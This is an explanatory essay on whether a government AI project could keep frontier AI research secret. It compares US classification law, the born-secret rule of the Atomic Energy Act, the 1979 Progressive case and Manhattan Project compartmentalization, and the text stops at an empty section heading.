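# Born-secret nuclear classification and the spread of AI research: could a state project keep frontier AI knowledge secret?

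## What would it mean to keep frontier AI knowledge secret?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build these models, in a field whose researchers have long published their methods, posted finished models for anyone to download and moved freely between employers. By contrast, the Manhattan Project, the wartime US programme that built the first atomic bombs, hid its work from the public and told each worker only what their task required, a practice called compartmentalization. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then created a legal category, Restricted Data, for information on nuclear weapons, fissile material and its use for energy. Under the "born secret" reading of the Act, such information is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it.

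Since 2024, several American writers and officials have called for a Manhattan Project for AI. In such a state project, the government would lead or control an effort to build the most capable AI. The name suggests secrecy, although some of the proposals hardly mention it. Whether a state project could keep its knowledge secret depends on how the government makes information secret and on what there is to hide when a company builds a model.

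### How ordinary classification works

Outside the nuclear field, information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. President Barack Obama set the rules in Executive Order 13526 in December 2009, published by the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system, as *Classified National Security Information* (2009). Under the order, four conditions must all hold. The official must have the authority to classify, which starts with the President and Vice President and passes to agency heads and named subordinates. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The subject must fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, cryptology, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. The official must also judge that disclosure could damage national security, and be able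 to describe the damage. The classification level depends on how severe that damage could be: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The official also sets an end date, by default ten years away and at most 25, with exceptions for the identities of human sources and for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Most staff don't make these decisions themselves but follow classification guides, which list what to mark and how. The Federation of American Scientists counted more than two thousand guides in use when Obama signed the order.

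For AI, the condition about ownership matters most. An official cannot classify a result under this order, however dangerous it looks, if a company's researchers reached it using the company's own money and computers. If they reached the same result under a government contract, an official could classify it. A contractor who produces something that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. A state project would therefore widen what officials may classify, because the government would be commissioning the work. Two other provisions limit this power. Officials must leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need to classify it, and they may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. Much AI research is a borderline case under the second provision, since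 a better way to train a model improves both translation software and cyberattacks.

### How a company makes a frontier model

Developing a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which run a single job together for weeks or months. The developer also needs data: text, computer code, images and, increasingly, problems whose answers a program can check. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the main training run, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and software compares the prediction with the actual fragment and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The software repeats this over trillions of fragments. Further training on worked examples, human ratings and checkable problems teaches the model to answer questions and carry out tasks. At every stage the developer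 relies on algorithmic insights, which are ideas about architecture, data or training that yield more capability from the same computing power. The finished weights are stored in files that fit on a few portable drives. Anyone with those files and enough chips can run the model without repeating the work that produced it.

### The proposal for a state project

The best-known official proposal comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China. All twelve commissioners approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which first recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain. Under the two measures it named, Congress would give the executive branch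 broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order at the front of a supplier's queue. Neither measure concerns secrecy. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the project would have to run through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had more or less left the method to the executive branch.

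Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made secrecy a central concern a few months earlier in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028 and to move a few hundred core researchers to a secure site because of the risk of espionage. He thought the companies guarded their work so poorly that China could steal both the model weights and the algorithmic insights behind them, and that no private firm could hold off a major intelligence service without the state's help.

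Others dispute the Manhattan Project as a model. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer the Apollo programme because it drew on the whole of society, while the Manhattan Project had a narrow focus. The two projects also differed greatly in secrecy, since NASA broadcast the Moon landing live on television. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, but grants that they capture the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals. The analogy has nonetheless caught on in government. Gibbons notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

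As of early December 2026, the United States has no state project of the kind Aschenbrenner described. The closest by reputation is the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that President Donald Trump launched in November 2025 and that officials compare to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. But its aim is to apply AI to scientific research, not to build a bigger chatbot. According to Huxiu's Chinese-language account *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), the Energy Department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications in July 2026, and universities lead 168 of them. A programme spread across so many university-led projects is unlikely to be suited to keeping secrets.

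The government has moved closer to the companies that build frontier models without taking over their work. An executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly bars reading the scheme as authority for mandatory licensing. The secrets it creates are the government's own. It calls for a classified process for testing how well models can conduct cyber operations, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models cross the threshold. It also protects the companies' secrets by attaching confidentiality and insider-risk requirements to the government's access. In the same week, Trump said that the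 government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). A minority shareholding would not obviously amount to the control that the classification order requires.

AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September. Trump then created a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its members.

 

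The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle the technology. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) describes plans for a system through which companies would report breaches and other incidents, and reports that the force did not discuss new laws or rules at that first meeting. In November, PBS News carried a report, *AP sources* (2026), that the White House had asked staff of the Commerce Department's AI standards centre to report informally to a White House office.

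By 4 December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, and three bills before Congress would let a new regulator block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect formalise what the administration already does, so the administration seems to have gone beyond the voluntary terms of June. These measures give the government a say over when a model comes out, but they do not give it the research.

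### Ideas, skill and files

An AI developer holds knowledge in at least three forms, and each leaks in a different way.

Ideas are the knowledge a researcher can explain to a colleague at a whiteboard. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. That finding can be stated in one sentence, and it changed how other companies spent their computing budgets. A person who remembers an idea like this can take it out of the building without anyone noticing.

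Skill, or tacit knowledge, is what people learn by doing the work and cannot fully write down. An experienced engineer knows how to keep a training run going when chips fail, and which small experiments are likely to give results that hold at a hundred times the scale. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom D'Agostino (2021) interviewed about nuclear secrecy, holds that written information is rarely enough to build a technology like the bomb. Someone who reads that chemistry can turn one form of plutonium into another still needs a chemist's training, and Wellerstein expected that he would die if he tried it himself. A country also needs the industrial plant. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed papers to the Soviet Union from inside the Manhattan Project. In Wellerstein's account, Soviet scientists used them to check their own results and coordinate their investigations, rather than as a blueprint.

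Files are different because a file can be the technology itself. Wellerstein's example is a computer virus, whose code is the finished product. Model weights come close to this. A thief who copies them has the capability at once if they have the chips to run it, whereas a thief who copied a bomb design in 1945 still needed years to build the bomb. But having the weights isn't enough to know how to train the next model. Training code and internal research notes fall somewhere in between because they are files that record ideas, and they are more useful to a team that already has the skill to use them.

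### From whom, for how long, and at what cost?

Keeping frontier AI knowledge secret means different things depending on whom it is kept from. The public sees what a company releases. A rival firm can also study the product closely and hire the people who made it. A foreign intelligence service can do both, and it can recruit insiders and break into networks. A measure that keeps knowledge from the public may do nothing to stop an intelligence service from getting it.

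How long a secret lasts matters just as much. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that the most charitable argument for nuclear secrecy is that it may slow other countries down and so give diplomacy more time, even if it stops nobody. Wellerstein thinks this argument is reasonable but hard to establish. For AI, the same argument depends on whether a delay of some months would be worth having, and the classification order's ten-year default doesn't help answer that.

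Secrecy also does harm, partly to the people who keep the secret. Researchers who cannot talk to one another repeat each other's mistakes, and outsiders cannot check their work. Wellerstein blames secrecy for leaving nuclear decisions that affect hundreds of millions of people to a very small group.

A secret can end in four ways:

- **Publication.** The holder releases it on purpose, in a paper, a patent or a downloadable model, or an agency declassifies it.
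- **Leak or theft.** Someone passes it on or takes it without permission. The information remains legally classified afterwards, because under Executive Order 13526 an unauthorised disclosure does not declassify anything. Carelessness has the same effect: Wellerstein once received two copies of one classification guide from two reviewers who had blacked out different passages, and could sometimes put the full text together.
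- **Independent rediscovery.** Another group finds the same result without access to the original work. No security measure inside the first project can prevent this.
- **Inference from a released product.** Outsiders learn from what the product does. The bare fact that something works tells rivals that the effort is worth making, as Hiroshima did. With AI they can go further and train a model of their own on the released model's outputs, a technique called distillation.

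The United States kept the design of the plutonium bomb from the American public throughout the war, but Fuchs gave it to the Soviet Union in 1945. Because of the secrecy, most of the people working on the bomb did not know what they were building. In September 2024, OpenAI withheld the training method and raw reasoning of its o1 model from rivals and the public, so users could not inspect how the model reached its answers. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and an account of its training.

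## What does the born-secret rule cover, and has it held up in court?

The government has gone to court only once to enforce the born-secret rule against a private party who defied it. In March 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. Six months later a newspaper printed much the same information and the government dropped the case, so no appeals court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

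### What the statute covers

Congress began with a much narrower rule. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, from December 1945, separated basic scientific information, which scientists could publish freely, from "related technical information", which a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could restrict. By April 1946 McMahon's committee had dropped the distinction and changed the section's title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, traced these changes in a study that the House Committee on Government Operations printed in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The members of McMahon's committee cared more about guarding "the secret" than the scientists did, and early in 1946 they learned of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. Wilson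 (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, adds that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, leaked the news of the spying in Canada while the committee was at work. Wilson suggests that the category of Restricted Data might never have existed without that leak.

Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 to let private companies build reactors, but it changed the definition of Restricted Data only slightly. Both definitions begin with "all data concerning".

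| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" | "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons" |
| Materials | production of "fissionable material" | production of "special nuclear material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium |
| Energy | use of that material to produce "power" | use of that material to produce "energy" |
| What the AEC may release | data it can publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security" | data it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security" |

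The change in the last row mattered most in practice. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, calls the 1946 test severe and thinks Congress meant the new wording to get more information declassified. Both definitions apply regardless of who produced the data. The data is secret without any official's decision, so the formal power Congress gave officials is the power to declassify it.

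The Energy Department inherited that power in 1977. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, it must continuously review Restricted Data and declassify whatever passes the "undue risk" test. Restricted Data has no set date for declassification, whereas officials who classify ordinary secrets normally have to set one.

The criminal penalties depend on a person's state of mind. Anyone who communicates Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life, and until 1969 the maximum penalty was death. The U.S. Code sets a maximum of ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine for someone who only had "reason to believe" the data would be used in that way. Acquiring the data is a crime under these provisions only if the person has one of those intentions. Current and former government employees, contractors and licensees also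 commit a lesser offence, which requires no harmful purpose, if they knowingly pass Restricted Data to someone they have reason to believe is unauthorised. The maximum penalty for that offence is a $12,500 fine.

A physicist who works out a bomb design alone at home therefore commits no crime by doing so. But Quist points out that the physicist may then hold information they are not cleared to possess.

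The government used the remaining power in 1979. When the department believes that someone "is about to engage" in a violation, the Attorney General may ask a court to forbid it. If the violation is a publication, the court's order is a prior restraint, which prevents the words from being published. A prosecution would come only after publication and would need a jury to convict.

### How private research came under the rule

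The AEC treated private information as Restricted Data from the start, although Hewlett found that its staff almost never used the words "born classified". In July 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark told the AEC that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant the law to cover all atomic development, whoever sponsored it. He admitted that the point was open to doubt and suggested that Congress add the words "whatever the source of origin". The AEC forwarded the letter to Congress's joint committee on atomic energy, but nothing came of it.

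For most of the 1950s the AEC could avoid the question. A company that wanted to build reactors needed the AEC's data, and to get it the company signed a contract or an access permit that bound it to the AEC's security rules. That changed in 1960 with the gas centrifuge, a machine that separates out the kind of uranium used in bombs. European companies had done much of the recent work, so American companies could begin without government secrets. But a cheap centrifuge in a small building would also suit a country that hoped to make bomb material unnoticed. In 1961 the AEC extended its permit rule to centrifuge companies whether or not they wanted its data.

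Three years later the staff drafted a regulation for what they came to call "Private Restricted Data". It stated for the first time that the definition covered work by people who had never taken part in a government atomic project. Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, thought Congress would have mentioned a step as drastic as controlling private research. He also read several sections of the Act as assuming that the person had received the data through a contract or licence. The AEC's lawyer, Franklin Parks, replied by appealing to the mood of 1946, when protecting the secret of the bomb came before everything else. Hewlett concludes that Parks "did not refute Barrett's arguments in a strict sense". When the AEC published the draft in 1967, the New York City Bar Association contrasted data that was "born secret" with all other defence information, which was "born free", and called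 the legal basis for controlling private work fragile. The American Civil Liberties Union objected that the rule was a prior restraint. The commissioners sent the legal questions out for another opinion in January 1969 and never issued the regulation.

The bar association thought the drafters of the Act did not foresee any of this, because important private research began only after 1954. Mary Cheh, a law professor whose analysis the House Committee on Government Operations also reprinted, found considerable evidence in the hearings that Congress thought of Restricted Data as information that the government owned. But Secretary of War Robert Patterson told McMahon's committee that the Espionage Act did not stop anyone from passing on military information "discovered or developed by private persons". So the committee had at least heard of the gap before it wrote the definition, though the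 text doesn't settle whether it meant to close it.

The definition of Restricted Data also covers some civilian work. In 1970 the physicist Keith Brueckner applied for a patent on fuel pellets for laser fusion, a possible energy source that relies on some of the physics of the hydrogen bomb. The AEC classified the application as Restricted Data until 1974. The patent office then refused the patent because the Act bars patents on inventions useful solely in an atomic weapon. In 1980 an appeals court overruled the office because the pellets had other uses. The Act's definition of Restricted Data has no such exception for information with a peaceful use.

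For thirty years hardly anyone challenged the rule, because the people officials approached complied. In 1950 the AEC asked *Scientific American* to cut passages from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and, according to Quist, destroyed the printing plates and 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped their centrifuge research at the AEC's request.

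In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. He said he was a below-average physics student and wanted to show that almost any intelligent person could do the same, so the government had better guard its plutonium. Zhang and Henderson report in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the government classified the paper and made it illegal to distribute. Phillips had no plutonium and nobody tested the design, so it may not have worked. But the episode shows that the government was willing to treat a student's synthesis of library material as a nuclear secret.

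### The Progressive case

*The Progressive* was a left-leaning monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken a few undergraduate science courses, for an article on government secrecy. He spent six months interviewing Energy Department officials, visiting weapons plants and museums, and reading the Congressional Record. Wilson notes that he also used encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had worked out the central idea of the hydrogen bomb with Stanislaw Ulam in 1951. The resulting drawings showed how the parts of such a bomb fit together.

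The editors sent a draft to several reviewers, including four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory who later described the episode in *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981). None of the four had worked on nuclear weapons or seen classified material on fusion bombs. They found serious technical errors in the draft, and some ideas that were new to them but that they thought any competent physicist would reach after working on the problem. The draft gave no sizes, proportions or exact shapes, and a country that started from it would still need a development programme costing billions of dollars. Even so, one of the four, George Stanford, worried that publication would make the bomb less mysterious and prompt somebody to start work on one when they otherwise would not have.

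Another reviewer, a graduate student, passed a copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rathjens urged the magazine not to print the article and, when the editors refused, gave it to the Energy Department. The editors then submitted their final version and asked officials to check its accuracy. The officials said it contained secret data. The government went to the federal court in Milwaukee on 8 March 1979 and obtained a temporary order the next day. On 26 March Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publication.

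Morland argued that everything in the article came from information the government had already released, and the Act excludes declassified data from the definition of Restricted Data. The government answered that the separate facts might be public, but that the article set out "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". On this argument, a person can create Restricted Data by putting public facts together. The argument has some merit, because working out which published hints are right, and how they fit together, is intellectual work that a weapons programme would otherwise have to do. But it has no obvious limit, because most good science writing puts known facts together in a new way.

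The Pentagon Papers case also supported the magazine. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, and Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed a restraint only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation. The Court ruled this way partly because Congress had passed no precise law authorising such an order, whereas in 1979 the government could cite the Atomic Energy Act. The magazine replied that the Act forbids people to "communicate" the data but does not mention publishing it. Cheh thought this argument weak, since publishing is an ordinary way of communicating, but she found no sign that Congress had known the injunction power might stop a newspaper or magazine. She also thought that if the Act covered private work at all, it was too broad to be upheld, because it treats every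 piece of atomic information as harmful.

Judge Warren, with some apprehension, sided with the government. He found that the article contained previously unpublished concepts. He wrote that most judges, weighing press freedom against "the right to continued life", would have no difficulty choosing life. That choice is hard to reconcile with Stewart's test, which requires direct and immediate damage, because the Argonne reviewers didn't think a reader could build anything from the draft.

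The government could not keep the information secret while the injunction stood. The four Argonne physicists wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain about how officials were using classification, and the Energy Department classified their letter. Chuck Hansen, an amateur student of nuclear weapons, sent an 18-page letter to three members of Congress and several newspapers, arguing that anyone could deduce Morland's concepts from published work. The department classified that letter too, and the Justice Department tried to stop a student paper in California from printing it. On 16 September 1979, the *Madison Press Connection* published Hansen's letter in full. Government lawyers then abandoned the case, and Morland's article appeared after a delay of about six months.

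The parties settled a year later. Judge Warren announced that the government would not prosecute anyone, and the parties released about 95 per cent of the sealed court papers. He refused to remove his orders from the record and left the defendants to pay their own legal costs of about $250,000.

The lawsuit itself may have revealed information. DeVolpi and colleagues could not tell from the draft how closely Morland's diagrams matched a real warhead, but the government's decision to sue gave foreign weapons designers good reason to think the match was close. A prior restraint works against a publisher the government can identify in advance and who obeys the order. It did not stop Hansen, who had no access to government files and needed only one newspaper willing to print his letter.

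No later ruling has settled whether the Act covers private information, or whether an injunction like Judge Warren's is constitutional. A prosecution would raise even harder questions. In views printed with a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, Representative Paul McCloskey accused the government of using the threat of prosecution to intimidate scientists while conceding that a prosecution would probably fail. He called on Congress to fix the law, but Congress has not changed the definition.

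Officials have since become more careful about private work. Under a regulation that the Energy Department issued in 1998 and later updated in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), only the secretary of energy or the deputy may classify information produced privately in the United States, and they must do so in writing. The department must also publish a notice of any such decision, but needn't reveal any details, according to FindLaw's *Can information generated by private entities that is not owned by, produced*. Secretary Spencer Abraham used this power on 26 June 2001 to classify private work on SILEX, a way of separating isotopes with lasers. Secrecy News's *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) still listed this as the most recent case and called the policy "constitutionally questionable".

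The regulation seems inconsistent with the born-secret idea, because if information is secret from its creation, it isn't clear what the secretary's signature adds. Under the same rules, officials must presume that new information within the definition is classified until they have reviewed it. For a private inventor, then, the rule now works rather like ordinary classification, except that the government need not own what it classifies. This safeguard may be temporary, because the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* would make many of the department's regulations, including these, expire on set dates unless the department renews them.

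### Could an AI model be born secret?

The Act covers data about nuclear weapons design, nuclear material and nuclear energy. A new way of training a language model does not fall into any of these categories, however dangerous the resulting model may be, so the born-secret rule gives a state project no power over AI research as such. The rule could apply when a model contains or produces nuclear information.

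Zhang and Henderson, of Princeton, think the born-secret rule may well cover what a language model writes. Starting from the government's 1979 argument, they reason that a model answering a question about bomb design may draw only on public sources and still combine them in a way nobody has published. They see a "high chance" that courts would hold a model liable for communicating Restricted Data in such a case. In practice the defendant would have to be the model's developer, since the Act punishes persons. They also believe the government could subpoena a developer to examine what its model produces.

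Model weights are a harder case. Zhang and Henderson suggest that an open-weight model might be born secret if the public could retrieve nuclear secrets from it, or that perhaps only the weights responsible for those secrets would be. If a company keeps the weights private and filters the answers, they think only the outputs might be born secret. The legal status of the weights would then depend on how well their owner can block certain answers, which is strange under a rule that makes information secret from its creation. Zhang and Henderson also describe safeguards added after training as fairly porous, so this distinction is less firm than it looks. Isolating the weights responsible for the secrets would be even harder, because training spreads what a model learns across a great many weights, and no one can reliably identify the ones that hold a bomb design.

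Intent is probably the hardest element to prove. To convict, prosecutors would have to show at least that the developer had reason to believe someone would use the data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson argue that Judge Warren more or less assumed this once he had found the article dangerous, and that developers' own statements are evidence of it. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that its models were "substantially closer" to posing real risks in areas that include nuclear weapons. But Judge Warren was deciding whether to delay an article, and his decision binds no other court. A jury would have to find beyond reasonable doubt that the company had reason to believe this, even though it may never have seen the model's answer. A general warning that models are becoming dangerous seems weak evidence for that. Using such warnings in court would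 also give developers a reason to stop testing for the danger, or at least to stop publishing what they find.

In practice, a company without security clearances also can't know exactly what is classified, and officials can't tell it without revealing part of the secret. Mistakes in a model's answer wouldn't help the company either, since the government treated Morland's draft as Restricted Data despite its serious errors.

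Developers and the Energy Department have so far dealt with this by cooperating. Since 2024, specialists from the department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US warheads, have tested Anthropic's Claude models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. In 2025 the agency and the company announced a classifier, a program that separates harmful nuclear conversations from harmless ones such as homework questions. They reported about 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary tests. This arrangement lets people who know the secrets judge the answers, and gives the company a filter without telling it everything the filter protects.

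A filter suits a company that runs its model on its own servers and can watch the traffic, but it does much less for an open-weight developer, whose users can run the model without it. Zhang and Henderson think that informal contacts may serve a handful of large companies but not the smaller ones now approaching the same capabilities. They ask the government to publish clear thresholds and a testing procedure that covers AI systems that can do research on their own and might reconstruct secrets that don't appear in their training data. But they also doubt whether restricting information is the right tool at all. They suggest that if ordinary people can reconstruct nuclear secrets with an AI model, governments may do better to concentrate on later steps towards a weapon. Phillips made much the same point about plutonium in 1976.

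The Act could apply more directly to a state project. If a national laboratory trained a model on classified weapons designs, the weights could fairly plainly contain Restricted Data, and the government would not need the disputed reading of the Act that covers private work to keep them secret. But the Act would still not cover the training method. To make AI methods born secret, Congress would need to pass a new statute specifying which ones. McMahon's committee faced a similar task in 1946, when it tried to separate basic science from the techniques that made the bomb possible. It could not find a workable line, and put nearly the whole field under control.

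## How did the Manhattan Project keep its work secret, and where did it fail?

Physicists first tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret in 1939, three years before the Army took charge of the bomb project and seven before Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act. That attempt failed within weeks because a laboratory in Paris would not take part. A second attempt in 1940 kept so much fission research out of the journals that a Soviet physicist noticed its absence.

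### The physicists censor themselves

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms by bombarding them with neutrons, the uncharged particles in an atom's nucleus. If each split, or fission, released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more atoms in a chain reaction that might release enough energy for a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York who had been thinking about such reactions since 1933, urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real.

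By mid-March 1939 the Columbia group had found that each fission released about two neutrons. Fermi disliked withholding the result, but he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris. Authors would send papers to the journals as usual, to establish who discovered what first, but the journals would not print them yet. Manuscripts would circulate only among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

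Joliot-Curie cabled back that his opinion was "to publish now". His team had already announced that fission releases some neutrons, and a garbled American news report made it look as if a laboratory in Washington had beaten them to it. As far as they knew, the pact was the idea of two refugees, and they didn't believe every laboratory would keep to it. If others published first, the team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. These reasons were sensible for any one laboratory, but they made a voluntary pact fragile, since anyone who expected a rival to publish had a reason to publish first. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Physicists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

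After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but most Americans carried on. Szilard held back a paper in February 1940 and later asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, so the result meant that graphite, a common form of carbon, would work. Fermi lost his temper, but he complied when a senior colleague, George Pegram, made the same request. Later that year, German scientists measured carbon, got the wrong answer and chose heavy water instead, which they never had enough of. Weart and Quist think the American figure could have changed the course of German research. This is probably the best evidence that the physicists' secrecy mattered, but its success also depended on luck, since a careful measurement in Germany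 would have revealed the same fact.

In April 1940 the government's uranium committee was still leaving censorship to the scientists. Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new bomb material, later named plutonium. Then, on 15 June, two Berkeley physicists who had not seen the connection to a bomb published the first step in that process. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. That month Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. The committee released harmless papers and sent sensitive ones to a limited list of researchers, and Breit promised that the sensitive papers would eventually be published under their original dates. Because the editors cooperated, an American rival could no longer publish first, which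 had been the main French worry.

### What Flyorov noticed

Before the war, Georgy Flyorov had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves. By 1942 he was a senior lieutenant in the Red Army, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He found nothing about fission in recent foreign physics journals. Since fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics, he concluded that American, British and German scientists were working on it in secret. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort, complaining that officials had ignored his earlier letters.

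It isn't clear how much the letter achieved. Igor Golovin, a veteran of the Soviet project, thought it "may have played some role", according to Pais (1990) in *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*. Stalin questioned four senior scientists that November and then approved a project. The Wilson Center, which publishes Soviet documents in translation, attributes the decision to both pressure from scientists and intelligence reports on the British and American work. Flyorov's inference was therefore one of several warnings, but he made it without help from spies.

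American censors also later worried that silence would attract attention. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or a list of materials that included uranium and plutonium. General Groves, the project's head, had feared that such a request might do more harm than good, and it did bring the word "plutonium" to the attention of newsrooms. However, the Office advised letting newspapers near the big plants in Tennessee and Washington State print some ordinary news. The Army had moved many people off their land in Washington, and a total blackout would have attracted more attention than stories about the resulting court cases.

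### Groves's rule in practice

Civilian scientists introduced compartmentalization before Groves arrived. President Roosevelt had created the National Defense Research Committee in June 1940 to bring scientists into weapons work, and Quist thinks its leaders adopted the practice largely to convince the armed services that academics could keep a secret. The Army then extended compartmentalization from research to almost everything the project did.

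Groves later called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" and wrote that each man should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing ...". According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the staff divided workers into small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. The staff also split up factory blueprints so that no one could infer the whole from one part, had equipment made in one place and assembled in another, and spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Plutonium was called "94", and Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, was called "Site Y". Workers at one uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were given a plausible but false account of what they were making. Badge colors showed how much a person was allowed to know. According to the Nuclear Museum, construction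 workers generally wore red or blue badges and leading scientists wore white ones.

Sites needed written agreements to exchange information. In June 1943 Groves met J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, and Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory that developed reactors. They agreed which facts the two laboratories could share and named the people who could share them. Information about reactor production, weapons and timetables was excluded from the exchange. For the most sensitive questions, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago.

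*Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021) describes how Oppenheimer won a battle for an exception inside Los Alamos. He told Groves that the scientists would make progress only if they could talk freely across specialities, and he set up regular colloquia where the heads of the research divisions discussed their problems and results. The Army compensated for this by isolating the laboratory from the outside. The site was remote and fenced, and from late 1943 censors read the mail.

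The rest of the project was far too large to seal off in this way. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) takes its figures from the project's classified history, now online as the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*. The workforce reached 125,310 in June 1944. Turnover among construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, averaged 20 per cent a month. The project made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945. Shapin cites Wellerstein's guess that perhaps one per cent of the employees knew before Hiroshima that they were building an atomic weapon.

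Officials vetted employees but accepted security risks to get people they needed. Oppenheimer had given money to Communist-backed causes, and his wife and brother were former party members. In June 1943 an Army investigator reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the party. Groves ordered his clearance in July anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". Groves later said that finishing the bomb quickly came before everything else, including security.

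The security volume of the official history, which the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* quotes, records what investigators looked into:

| Type of case | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Classified information reaching unauthorised people | more than 1,500 |
| General "subversive" investigations | more than 1,000 |
| Suspected sabotage | 200 |
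| Suspected espionage | 100 |

Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943, for instance, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, the kind of uranium used in the Hiroshima bomb. Agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

The investigators found no proof of German or Japanese espionage against the project during the war. But Oppenheimer told senators in 1945 that by 1944 every physicist in the country knew what Los Alamos was doing, because so many of their colleagues had disappeared to one remote place. They kept quiet out of loyalty, and according to the official history, the workforce also protected information largely out of patriotism.

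### What the compartments cost

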